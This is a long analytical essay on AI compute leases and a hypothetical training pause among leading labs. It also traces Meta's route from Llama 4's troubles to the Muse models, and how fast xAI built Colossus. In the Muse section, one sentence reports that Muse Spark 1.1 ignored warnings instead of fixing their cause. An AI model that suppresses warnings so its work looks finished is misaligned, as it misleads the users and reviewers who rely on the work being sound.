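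By October the companies had enlarged the deal. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should be in December. Neither side can give notice on one of the two agreements until January 2027, or on the other until March 2027.

The price gives a rough idea of how many chips this covers. If the additional chips cost the same as the first 325,000, Anthropic will have about 800,000 in total. But Google also rents from SpaceX, and it agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than twice as much per chip, presumably for newer hardware. If Anthropic's additional chips cost what Google pays, its total would be about 550,000.

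If Anthropic stopped training in early December 2026, it would at first keep the leased machines and owe the full rent. The rent is a monthly fee for capacity, so it would be the same whether Anthropic used the chips for training, for Claude's customers or for safety research.

In January either company could give notice on one of the agreements, and SpaceX would get those chips back in April and the rest around the end of May. Both dates could be about a month later, depending on the exact days in January and March when the notice periods open. A three-month pause would therefore end before SpaceX got any chips back, but a year-long pause would leave it at least five months to use them all. If Anthropic paid the full rate from December through May, the bill would be about $18.6 billion.

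At first sight, Anthropic wouldn't want to leave its Colossus deal during a pause. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the chips would go mainly to running Claude for subscribers, and subscribers would still be using Claude during a pause.

But Anthropic can move work between suppliers. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building, which divides its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors rented from others. If Anthropic stopped training on Amazon's chips, it could use them to serve Claude's users, and it owes Amazon the money either way. SpaceX's chips are also probably the most expensive it rents. Anthropic told investors that $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. It didn't name the supplier, but Cape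 Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX lease first.

Anthropic's accounts suggest it would have plenty of room. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost it 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion, going by Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Serving customers cost only $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So paying customers accounted for roughly a quarter of the total, and most of the rest was probably research. (Kahn puts research compute alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than Zinner's total. The two figures don't fit together, but both make research the larger use.)

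That room might not last. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter. If its customers' need for compute grew at that rate each quarter, that need would rise from 25 percent of a fixed stock of chips to all of it in under a year.

But SpaceX could give notice on the same dates even if Anthropic wanted to keep every chip for safety research.

SpaceX would then have to find a use for Colossus 1, which mixes at least three types of Nvidia chip. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Mixed chips are a serious problem for a big pre-training run, because the chips exchange results at every step and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. They matter much less for small experiments, for reinforcement learning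 attempts that can run separately, or for answering Grok users' questions. SpaceXAI could move that work to Colossus 1 and keep Colossus 2, where it already trains Grok, for the big runs.

In theory, 325,000 chips at least as fast as an H100 are enough for a 90-day run of 10^27 operations, but SpaceXAI probably couldn't link them well enough for a single run that large. It could instead do several smaller runs at once, or a very large number of experiments, which would help more if it had nobody left to copy.

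### Chips under long contracts

The contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much harder to end. Anthropic has promised to spend a minimum with each of them, $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it falls short with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. A pause in training wouldn't release Anthropic from these commitments, and as long as it pays, the cloud companies have no obvious right to give the machines to someone else.

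Anthropic could afford to pay for unused chips for a while. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the payments due in the year starting in October 2026 at $70.7 billion. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and had $17.0 billion in revenue in the previous three months.

A long pause would be much harder on Anthropic. Kahn points out that most of its customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. If Meta or SpaceXAI caught up and sold a similar model for less, Anthropic's revenue could fall while its bills kept rising. It would then be far more willing to give up chips.

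Amazon could get chips back by agreement, whatever the original contract allows. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year. If many of those chips were idle while Amazon had customers waiting, both companies would be better off if Anthropic returned some and paid less. This is probably the quickest way for Amazon or Microsoft to gain compute from a slowdown. A lab that had slowed for safety might refuse, or insist that the chips go to cloud customers and not to a rival's research. That condition would be hard to enforce, because Amazon could put customers on the returned chips and train its own models on the ones those customers would otherwise have used.

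The hardware that Amazon and Microsoft rent out would suit them better than Colossus 1 suits SpaceXAI. Amazon designed Trainium itself and used it in post-training Ergo. Microsoft already shares its Fairwater sites with OpenAI.

Chips not yet installed could matter more than any of these. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are subject to conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or to termination rights. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft hasn't delivered. A lab that had slowed would also have less reason to sign new contracts. In November, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported Musk saying that Anthropic may want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. That is about as much as Musk hopes to add in all of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese report. If Anthropic didn't want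 it, SpaceXAI could get the new machines first, without having to end a lease or sort out old chips.

But some of those machines might never be built. Developers can borrow to build data centres because a tenant has promised to pay for them, as Global Data Center Hub explains. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent and Oracle's 6 percent on the day in October when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A slowdown by both OpenAI and Anthropic would be a much larger shock. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could still build with their own money, but suppliers that depend on borrowing might have to cancel sites.

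### Why a landlord might leave the chips with its tenant

SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it about $5.03 billion in rent in the third quarter. That is more than a third of SpaceX's revenue and two thirds of its AI segment's revenue. At $3.1 billion a month, the rent would be about $37 billion a year, more than half of what analysts expect SpaceX to spend on everything it builds in 2026.

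The income from renting out compute evidently appeals to Musk. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, and warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might leave in 2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back but he expected the opposite.

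The rent gives SpaceX a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant, but only a weak reason not to train a frontier-sized model, because training one would mean giving up only a small part of the rent. At June's prices, 32,000 chips bring in about $123 million a month. Using them for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would cost SpaceX roughly $370 million in lost rent, about 1 percent of what Anthropic will soon be paying in a year.

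Amazon's income is similarly concentrated. Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19 percent of the order backlog at Amazon's cloud business. If Amazon counts OpenAI's contract in full, the two labs together account for over 40 percent.

Microsoft and Amazon also own stakes in the AI companies that rent their computers. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that are now converting into nonvoting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a further $5 billion from Amazon in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones, and a commitment of up to $5 billion from Microsoft in November 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after its October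 2025 restructuring, though that stake would shrink if OpenAI sold new shares to others.

A company that profits when Claude or ChatGPT does well has less need to beat it. Amazon's and Microsoft's investments should make them reluctant to do anything that badly hurts a tenant, such as refusing to renew a contract it depends on. But the investments give them no reason to turn down chips that a tenant doesn't want. If anything, a shareholder would be pleased to see Anthropic stop paying for idle machines. SpaceX isn't among the investors that Forlini names, so it may have less to lose from falling out with its tenant.

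The argument from lost rent is also weakest if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all slow down, which is the case considered here. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if Anthropic left, it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models, because frontier compute was so scarce. It already has other tenants, including Google and the start-up Reflection AI, which agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). But compute is scarce largely because of OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed 89 percent of the contracts in AIStockWire's tally. If they and Google all cut back at once, many chips would come onto the market and rents would fall. SpaceX would then give up much less rent by using its chips for Grok.

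The firms most likely to gain compute from a slowdown would then be SpaceXAI, because its lease is short, and any company with the cash to rent or build the capacity that the leading labs no longer wanted. Amazon and Microsoft would mostly have to wait for a tenant to agree to give up capacity.

### Landlords as enforcers

A cloud provider could also help hold the AI labs that rent its computers to a slowdown. It knows how many chips each lab has and how much power they draw, and it may be able to see how much data passes between them. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock and exchanging data in sync, while the load from serving a lab's users rises and falls with the working day. The provider would therefore have a fair chance of noticing a large run that a lab had promised not to start.

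Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot, because during much of it the model generates text, just as it does for customers. The owner of the computers would probably need the renting company's records to tell training from customer use.

If a tenant broke its promise, SpaceX could give 90 days' notice, which is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks. Faster penalties would require new contract terms or a law. For example, a government could require cloud companies to limit how many chips a lab may link together and to cut off any lab that exceeds the limit.

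These landlords compete with their tenants, which makes them poor monitors. SpaceXAI would gain from an accusation that shut down Anthropic's research, even if it were false, and inspecting a tenant's work closely enough to be sure would reveal much about its methods. Nobody would be monitoring the landlord's own model team either. An outside inspector with access to all the sites would avoid the conflict of interest and cover the landlords' teams too.

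Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years to lease chips in dedicated data centres that outside partners manage. Its largest infrastructure partner this year is the chip company Broadcom, which has no frontier model of its own. As more of Anthropic's work moves to sites like these, SpaceX and the big cloud companies will be less able to take chips back from it or check what it does with them.

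## Meta: whether a research tradition and hiring produce frontier models

Meta has about as much computing power as a leading lab and doesn't rent its big sites to one, so its chance of taking the lead depends mostly on the depth of its research. It has employed some of the world's best AI researchers since 2013, yet in 2025 its main language model did so badly that the company started again with new people.

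### FAIR and the first LLaMA

Meta, then called Facebook, founded its research lab FAIR in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. LeCun later said the lab had plenty of money and little pressure to make anything profitable. Researchers largely chose their own problems, published their results and released their code, which helped Meta recruit academics who would not have joined a secretive company.

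FAIR's output was excellent. In 2017 it released PyTorch, software for building and training neural networks, which OpenAI adopted in 2020. Its Mask R-CNN (2017) and Segment Anything (2023) became standard tools for picking out the objects in an image. It also did much of the early work on *self-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from raw data, without human labels, by predicting hidden parts of it. FAIR applied self-supervised learning to speech in wav2vec and photographs in DINO.

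Pre-training a language model is self-supervised learning too, and FAIR trained some large ones. In 2022 it released OPT, roughly a copy of OpenAI's two-year-old GPT-3. That November it released a demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but Meta took the demo down after three days because users kept getting convincing nonsense from it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later.

The first LLaMA followed in February 2023, from a team of 14. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, which was more than thirteen times its size, on most tests. The team achieved this mainly by training small models on far more text than was usual, with a network design other labs had already published. It was superb work, but closer to very good execution than to the discovery of a new method.

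A lab like FAIR might not produce the best language models, for a few reasons. A frontier model needs a lot of people to work on one thing for a long time, and much of the work is dull, such as removing duplicate web pages, keeping thousands of chips running, and writing tests that nobody outside the lab will see. None of that makes a good paper, so a lab where people pick their own topics will probably do too little of it. Publishing also lets rivals benefit, as they did from PyTorch. And LeCun, FAIR's most influential scientist, doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. He preferred *world models*, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change, so he wasn't pushing FAIR toward what OpenAI was doing.

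Google published the Transformer and is now a leading lab, so a strong publication record doesn't rule out success. But in 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups and set them to work on Gemini. Meta instead created a separate product group, GenAI, which made Llama 2 and its successors while FAIR continued its research.

### Where FAIR's people went

Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the 14 LLaMA authors, left Meta within months to co-found Mistral, a French AI company, and several of their co-authors joined them. By May 2025 only three of the 14 still worked at Meta, according to a count by Business Insider. One of the three was Hugo Touvron, the lead author, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu et al., 2026) lists him among that model's core contributors.

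In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, many of them at FAIR, but spared the new team building its next large model. The following month LeCun told colleagues that he planned to leave and start his own company (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). He has since called Alexandr Wang, who took over Meta's AI work in summer 2025, young and inexperienced.

LeCun's exit probably did little harm to Meta's work on language models, because he had lost interest in them. Meta lost more when most of the original LLaMA researchers left before it finished Llama 4, because they had shown that they could train a good language model cheaply.

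### Llama 4 and the LMArena version

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, its first mixture-of-experts models. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion for any one token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) previewed a third model, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters, used 288 billion per token, and was still in training. Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs.

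The trouble started with LMArena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the time. Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417, close to the top of the table, but the version people could download was a different model.

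LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental model wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the site tested the ordinary Maverick, it ranked below the older GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AINews reported.

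Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports, despite its title, that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. Still, a reader of the launch post could easily have mistaken 1417 for the released model's score.

Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to public tests. A Meta executive flatly denied this at the time, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 LeCun said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. This isn't the same as training on the answers, but it means that no single Llama 4 model was as good as the published scores suggested.

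The models also did poorly on long documents in independent tests. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens at once, but had trained it on stretches of only 256,000. Handling anything longer depended on the model's ability to generalise beyond its training.

### Why Behemoth failed

Meta said in April that the unfinished Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta never released the model. Lockwood's *Llama 4* attributes the decision to poor performance.

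Lack of chips wasn't the problem. If Meta trained Behemoth on 30 trillion tokens, about the size of the Llama 4 data mix, the run took

6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

or about half of 10^26. Meta used 32,000 chips that managed 3.9 × 10^14 operations a second each, so the job would have taken about 48 days.

Behemoth needed only about 40 percent more computation than Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. By the same formula, Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and it was the best open model in the world when it came out. The big difference was the design. Llama 3.1 was a plain, well-understood network, and Meta changed several important things about it at once for Behemoth.

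The most detailed account of what went wrong is *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). It is an outside reconstruction by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, and Meta hasn't confirmed it.

They blame *chunked attention* first. Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In the standard version, the model compares each token with every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length and reaches about 500 billion for a million tokens. Chunked attention cuts the text into blocks and compares tokens only within a block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, the number falls to about 4 billion.

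The drawback is that the first token of each block has nothing before it to draw on. Some layers of Behemoth still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think these weren't enough. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and it has to use results from several blocks earlier. Patel and colleagues believe Meta didn't notice the problem because it lacked good tests for long texts.

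The next suspect is the way Behemoth assigned tokens to its *experts*, the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. Most developers have the software pick the best expert or experts for each token. This can overload a few experts and leave others idle. Meta at first did it the other way round, so that the software picked the best tokens for each expert. If T is the number of tokens in a batch, E the number of experts and K the average number of experts per token, each expert gets

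N = K × T / E

tokens. With 128,000 tokens, Behemoth's 16 experts and K = 1, that is 8,000 each. The load is perfectly even, which keeps the chips busy. But the software may pick some tokens several times and others not at all. It also works badly once people use the model, because a model writes one token at a time and there is no large batch to pick from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues think the result was clearly worse than if it had used that method from the start.

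Meta also switched its data partway through, from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler. That should have been an improvement, but the team struggled to clean and deduplicate the new data, which it had never done on such a scale.

Patel and colleagues attribute all of this to a management failure. Different groups wanted different designs, nobody had the authority to choose between them, and some ideas went into the final model without a proper test at small scale. LeCun blames Mark Zuckerberg for pushing the team to go too fast, according to Windows Central. The two explanations are compatible, since a team in a hurry is likely to skip small-scale tests. But LeCun had left Meta on poor terms before he said this and had his own company to promote, and GenAI, not FAIR, had built Llama 4.

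Writing before the failure, Meta acknowledged only that post-training such a large model was a "significant challenge". To keep only the best fine-tuning examples, the team threw out 95 percent of them, compared with about half for the smaller models.

Large runs go wrong at good labs too. Patel and colleagues describe how OpenAI, while working on GPT-4.5, thought the model was generalising unusually well, then found that some of its private test code was also in public data and the model had memorised it. Meta's record counts against it because it did well with a known recipe but badly when it tried several less familiar ideas together, and a lab has to combine such ideas successfully again and again to push the frontier.

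### The hiring drive

Zuckerberg responded by buying a new team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Wang, its chief executive, came to run Meta's AI work. Wang brought people from Scale's evaluation lab, which had helped create Humanity's Last Exam. If Patel and colleagues are right about Behemoth, data and testing were two of the things Meta most needed.

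The new organisation was Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a small group called TBD Lab at its centre. Zuckerberg personally recruited for it. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, about a hundred times what comparable researchers earned, and say some people at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars.

Fifty researchers at $50 million a year would cost Meta $2.5 billion, less than 2 percent of its capital spending for 2026. If a few of them can prevent another failure like Behemoth, their pay may well be worth it.

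*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, lists many of the people who joined Meta. The company had hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, most from OpenAI and a handful from Anthropic and Google. Later hires included four members of the founding team of Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

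Meta's recruits from OpenAI matter most here because several of them knew OpenAI's unpublished training method. OpenAI had named Shengjia Zhao, Trapit Bansal, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung among the foundational contributors to o1.

In the summer of 2025, at least two of Meta's new researchers went back to OpenAI within weeks of joining. In April 2026 Meta hired three people from OpenAI's computing team, and one of them had quit by July over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group. *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) describes that group as having too many middle managers and tending to over-engineer. Santosh Janardhan, who runs the group and has been at Meta since 2009, will leave in early 2027, according to 财经网's *Meta基础设施主管与工程联席主管将离职* (2026).

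Andrew Tulloch's case shows how hard it is to retain researchers with money. Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines. He refused a Meta offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion, then rejoined the company a few months later on undisclosed pay (this history is from 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*). He left again in September 2026. He had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse assistant, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

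In July, Kan and colleagues wrote that they would lose much of their confidence in Meta if it let its top researchers leave. One departure doesn't show that this is happening, and two weeks earlier Meta had hired Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines. Metz had returned to OpenAI only that year (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Meta's knowledge of how other labs work is therefore fairly recent, but people who change jobs this often may soon take Meta's methods to another lab.

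Besides hiring stars, Meta moved about 3,000 of its engineers in late May into a group that builds reinforcement learning tasks and the software to score them. For comparison, experts working through Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of such tasks, put in 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 4,800 full-time jobs. Few companies could assign that many software engineers to this work, which doesn't depend on anyone having a brilliant idea.

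### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The first sign of the new team's work came in December 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Meta was training a closed model code-named Avocado and using the open-weights models Gemma from Google, gpt-oss from OpenAI and Qwen from Alibaba in the process, according to The Decoder. Meta almost certainly released Avocado in April as Muse Spark. It's unclear from the report whether Meta trained Avocado on the other models' answers or used them for something more modest, such as filtering data.

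Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the new methods. Over nine months, the team rebuilt its pre-training, changing the network design, the way training adjusts the parameters, and the choice of data. Tests on a series of small models suggested that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

Meta's tenfold saving is less impressive than it sounds. If the compute needed at the frontier falls about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a lab that merely kept pace would have achieved a sixfold saving in the twelve months between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, and a tenfold saving in about fifteen. Meta ought to have gained faster than the frontier did, because it started from a poor model and better methods were already in use elsewhere. Meta also said that Muse Spark was much more efficient than the leading base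 models "available for comparison", but that excludes the most important ones, because the leading labs don't release their base models.

Meta published two measures of Muse Spark's performance during reinforcement learning. *Pass@1* is how often the model gets a task right on a single attempt, and *pass@16* is how often at least one of 16 attempts is right. Training sometimes raises only pass@1, which means the model has become more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally but hasn't learned to do new ones. For Muse Spark, both measures rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose on tasks that Meta had kept out of training.

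This is good news for Meta, because reinforcement learning at large scale often becomes unstable. But OpenAI had published a similar curve for o1 in September 2024, 19 months earlier.

Meta also penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long. At first its answers improved as its reasoning got longer. Then the penalty took effect, and the model learned to solve the same problems in far fewer tokens. After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further. Its Contemplating mode runs several copies of the model on a problem in parallel. Neither idea was new. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had described a length penalty in early 2025, and *Life After Llama* compares Contemplating mode with a feature of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

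Outside testing shows how quickly the models improved after that. The table's judgments come from Kan and colleagues, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) and LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026).

| Model | Release (2026) | Outside judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Behind the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most tests |
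| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | About level with Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | Third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | October 12 | Level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, below Claude Opus 5.5 |

On its own, Muse Spark was a poor return on the billions Meta had spent, because it was a closed model that was worse than ones anybody could download. Kan and colleagues argued that the rate of improvement mattered more than the starting point, though they weren't using Meta's models. When they tried Muse Spark 1.1, some of their engineers found that it ignored warnings instead of fixing the cause. Even on an optimistic view, they didn't expect Meta to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of 2026. On public index scores, Meta nearly caught up in October.

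Muse Wonder and Wonder Full use larger base models than Muse Spark did. That makes two successful base models in a row, which suggests that Meta has some research depth and has fixed whatever went wrong in scaling up Behemoth.

Meta has also become good at small, cheap models. Muse Ember, from November, matches Claude Haiku 5.5 on the main index at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

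Muse Glimmer, the small open model, is useful because outsiders can inspect its design. A running language model stores some data for each token it has read. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* lists 52 kibibytes per token for Glimmer and 840 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, Glimmer needs about 5 gibibytes and Gemma about 80, so Glimmer can run on a good home computer.

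Part of the saving comes from *sliding-window attention*, in which the model compares each token with a fixed number of tokens just before it. Patel and colleagues said Meta should have used this method in Behemoth instead of chunks, and other labs, including Google, were already using it. So at least in this model, Meta corrected its mistake by adopting a known technique and combining it with others unusually well.

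### Whether Meta rebuilt a lab or bought known methods

Meta went from the Scale deal to Muse Wonder in 16 months. This could show that a company with enough money and a determined chief executive can build a near-frontier lab almost from nothing. A less favorable interpretation is that Meta paid people to bring over methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already found, and has yet to find one of its own.

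Considerable evidence supports the unfavorable reading. Nearly everything Meta has disclosed about the Muse models has a clear precedent elsewhere. It hired people who had worked on o1, and it reportedly used other companies' models to help train its own. No leading lab is known to have adopted a method that Meta Superintelligence Labs showed first.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because Meta has the same reasons as the leading labs to hide its best methods. Anthropic would also fail a test that counted only published discoveries. Meta's Active Memory and Active Focus features, for remembering a user's circumstances and sticking with a long task, might depend on something new. Meta has described what they do but not how it trained them.

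Another test is whether Meta leads everyone in any field, since a company can't get ahead just by copying. Meta claims to lead in personal and professional agents, but results on AutomationBench-AA, the office-work test, show little lead, if any. Muse Wonder scored about 68 percent, level with GPT-6 Astra, slightly below Claude Opus 5.5 and about 8 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder Full may do better. The far cheaper Muse Ember got the same score as Muse Wonder, so either the test is poor at separating Meta's models or Meta trained both heavily on that kind of task.

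The timing of Meta's hiring is the strongest evidence that it did more than copy other labs. Most of the famous recruits left their old labs in the summer of 2025, so their knowledge of those labs ended then. The leading labs' models improved enormously over the next year. If Meta had only reproduced the methods of mid-2025, Muse Wonder should have trailed far behind the models of September 2026, even with more compute, but it came close to them. Later recruits, papers and open models must have supplied some of what was missing, though Metz arrived only seven weeks before the launch, too late to have had much to do with the base model. Meta's researchers probably worked out a good deal for themselves, even if other labs already knew much of it.

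Meta has shown that it can catch up quickly and train large models without another major failure. It is still unclear whether it can produce the next advance like OpenAI's o1. Behemoth is a reason for doubt, although most of the people now in charge were not involved in it.

Suppose that Meta is four months behind, counting unreleased models, and that it can copy at the leaders' old speed but makes new discoveries at half that speed. If the three leading labs paused for a year, Meta would catch up after four months and end the year four months ahead. If they only slowed to half speed, Meta would catch up after eight months and then stay level with them. Half speed is a generous guess for Meta's discoveries if the unfavorable reading is right. At a quarter of the leaders' old speed, Meta would end the year-long pause two months ahead.

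Hiring from the paused labs would help Meta most in the first few months. Later recruits would have less and less to teach Meta, because their old employers would have stopped training the models needed to test new methods.

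## SpaceXAI: whether fast construction produces frontier models

While Meta tried to catch up by hiring researchers, Elon Musk bet more heavily on machines. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, a document for its June 2026 share listing, that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", meaning chips, data centres and power. If that's right, the firm that builds fastest should eventually have the best model, and Musk's company has probably built faster than any other.

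### Building Colossus

In early 2024 xAI looked at several sites before Musk chose a factory in Memphis, Tennessee, that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. Because the building was already standing, xAI could start work on the interior immediately. On September 2, 2024, Musk posted that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were running there, 122 days after work began, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to NVIDIA, which helped build the site, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

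xAI called the site Colossus and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company recalls hearing that the job would take 24 months. (The same page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full size in February 2025. That is two months more than 122 plus 92, so neither count includes the time between the two phases.)

Electricity was a bigger problem than the building. The first 100,000 chips needed up to 150 megawatts, and the factory's grid connection could supply only 8. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports that xAI often needed power sooner than the grid could supply it. xAI brought in portable gas turbines and fed them from a nearby gas main. By April 2025 it had 35 turbines, which could generate 422 megawatts in total. It also installed 168 Tesla Megapack batteries. Chips in a large training run start and stop calculating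 together, so their power demand jumps up and down, and batteries can smooth out the jumps.

xAI ran the turbines before it had an air permit. The county health department said that it regulated gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Residents and environmental groups objected to the extra smog-forming pollution. The county granted a permit in July 2025, ten months after Colossus started up. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use.

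By then xAI was well into building Colossus II, on land it had bought nearby in March 2025 and across the state line in Mississippi. SpaceX says the first cluster there took 91 days. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites a longer SemiAnalysis estimate of six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for large sites built by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The 91-day and six-month figures probably start at different points.

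Bisnow's estimate that a gigawatt was possible three months later, around the end of 2025, was too optimistic. In its listing document, SpaceX gave a combined total of about a gigawatt for both sites, including roughly 300 megawatts at the original Colossus.

Colossus II was also cheap to build. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the listing document put the cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. At that rate SpaceX would save about $8 billion per gigawatt. The $2.7 million figure appears to exclude the chips, which cost much more than the building.

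Permit disputes continued at xAI's new site, Colossus II. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups sued the company, alleging that the site lacked permits required by the federal Clean Air Act. Reuters reported in July that the site had 59 gas turbines and that their potential emissions were far above the level at which federal permits are required.

### Which parts of the speed others could copy

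A rich competitor could copy much of this. It could buy an empty factory, rent turbines and order the same batteries, and NVIDIA sells the networking equipment used in Memphis to other customers. Good sites are scarcer than equipment, though, because they need a gas main, plenty of water and a chance of a bigger grid connection.

Other companies would find it harder to copy the legal risk xAI took. Part of xAI's speed came from running turbines before dealing with the permit, and the federal announcement has made that riskier. Microsoft and Amazon need the goodwill of local officials at many sites, so they have more to lose from a fight over one of them. Musk can also move supplies between his companies. In December 2023 he had Nvidia redirect 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X.

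The time saved is worth a lot of computation. At 40 percent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. Finishing in 122 days instead of two years gave xAI about 608 extra days, or

608 × 3.5 × 10^24 ≈ 2.1 × 10^27 operations

which is enough for 21 training runs of 10^26. But this advantage is temporary. Once a competitor's slower site opens, its chips work just as well, and in the meantime xAI's researchers had to find something useful for theirs to do.

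### What the machines produced

The table lists the main Grok models since Colossus opened. The sizes come from Musk's statements, as reported by IANS, IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) and 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

| Model | Release | Parameters | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 3 trillion | Pre-training on Colossus |
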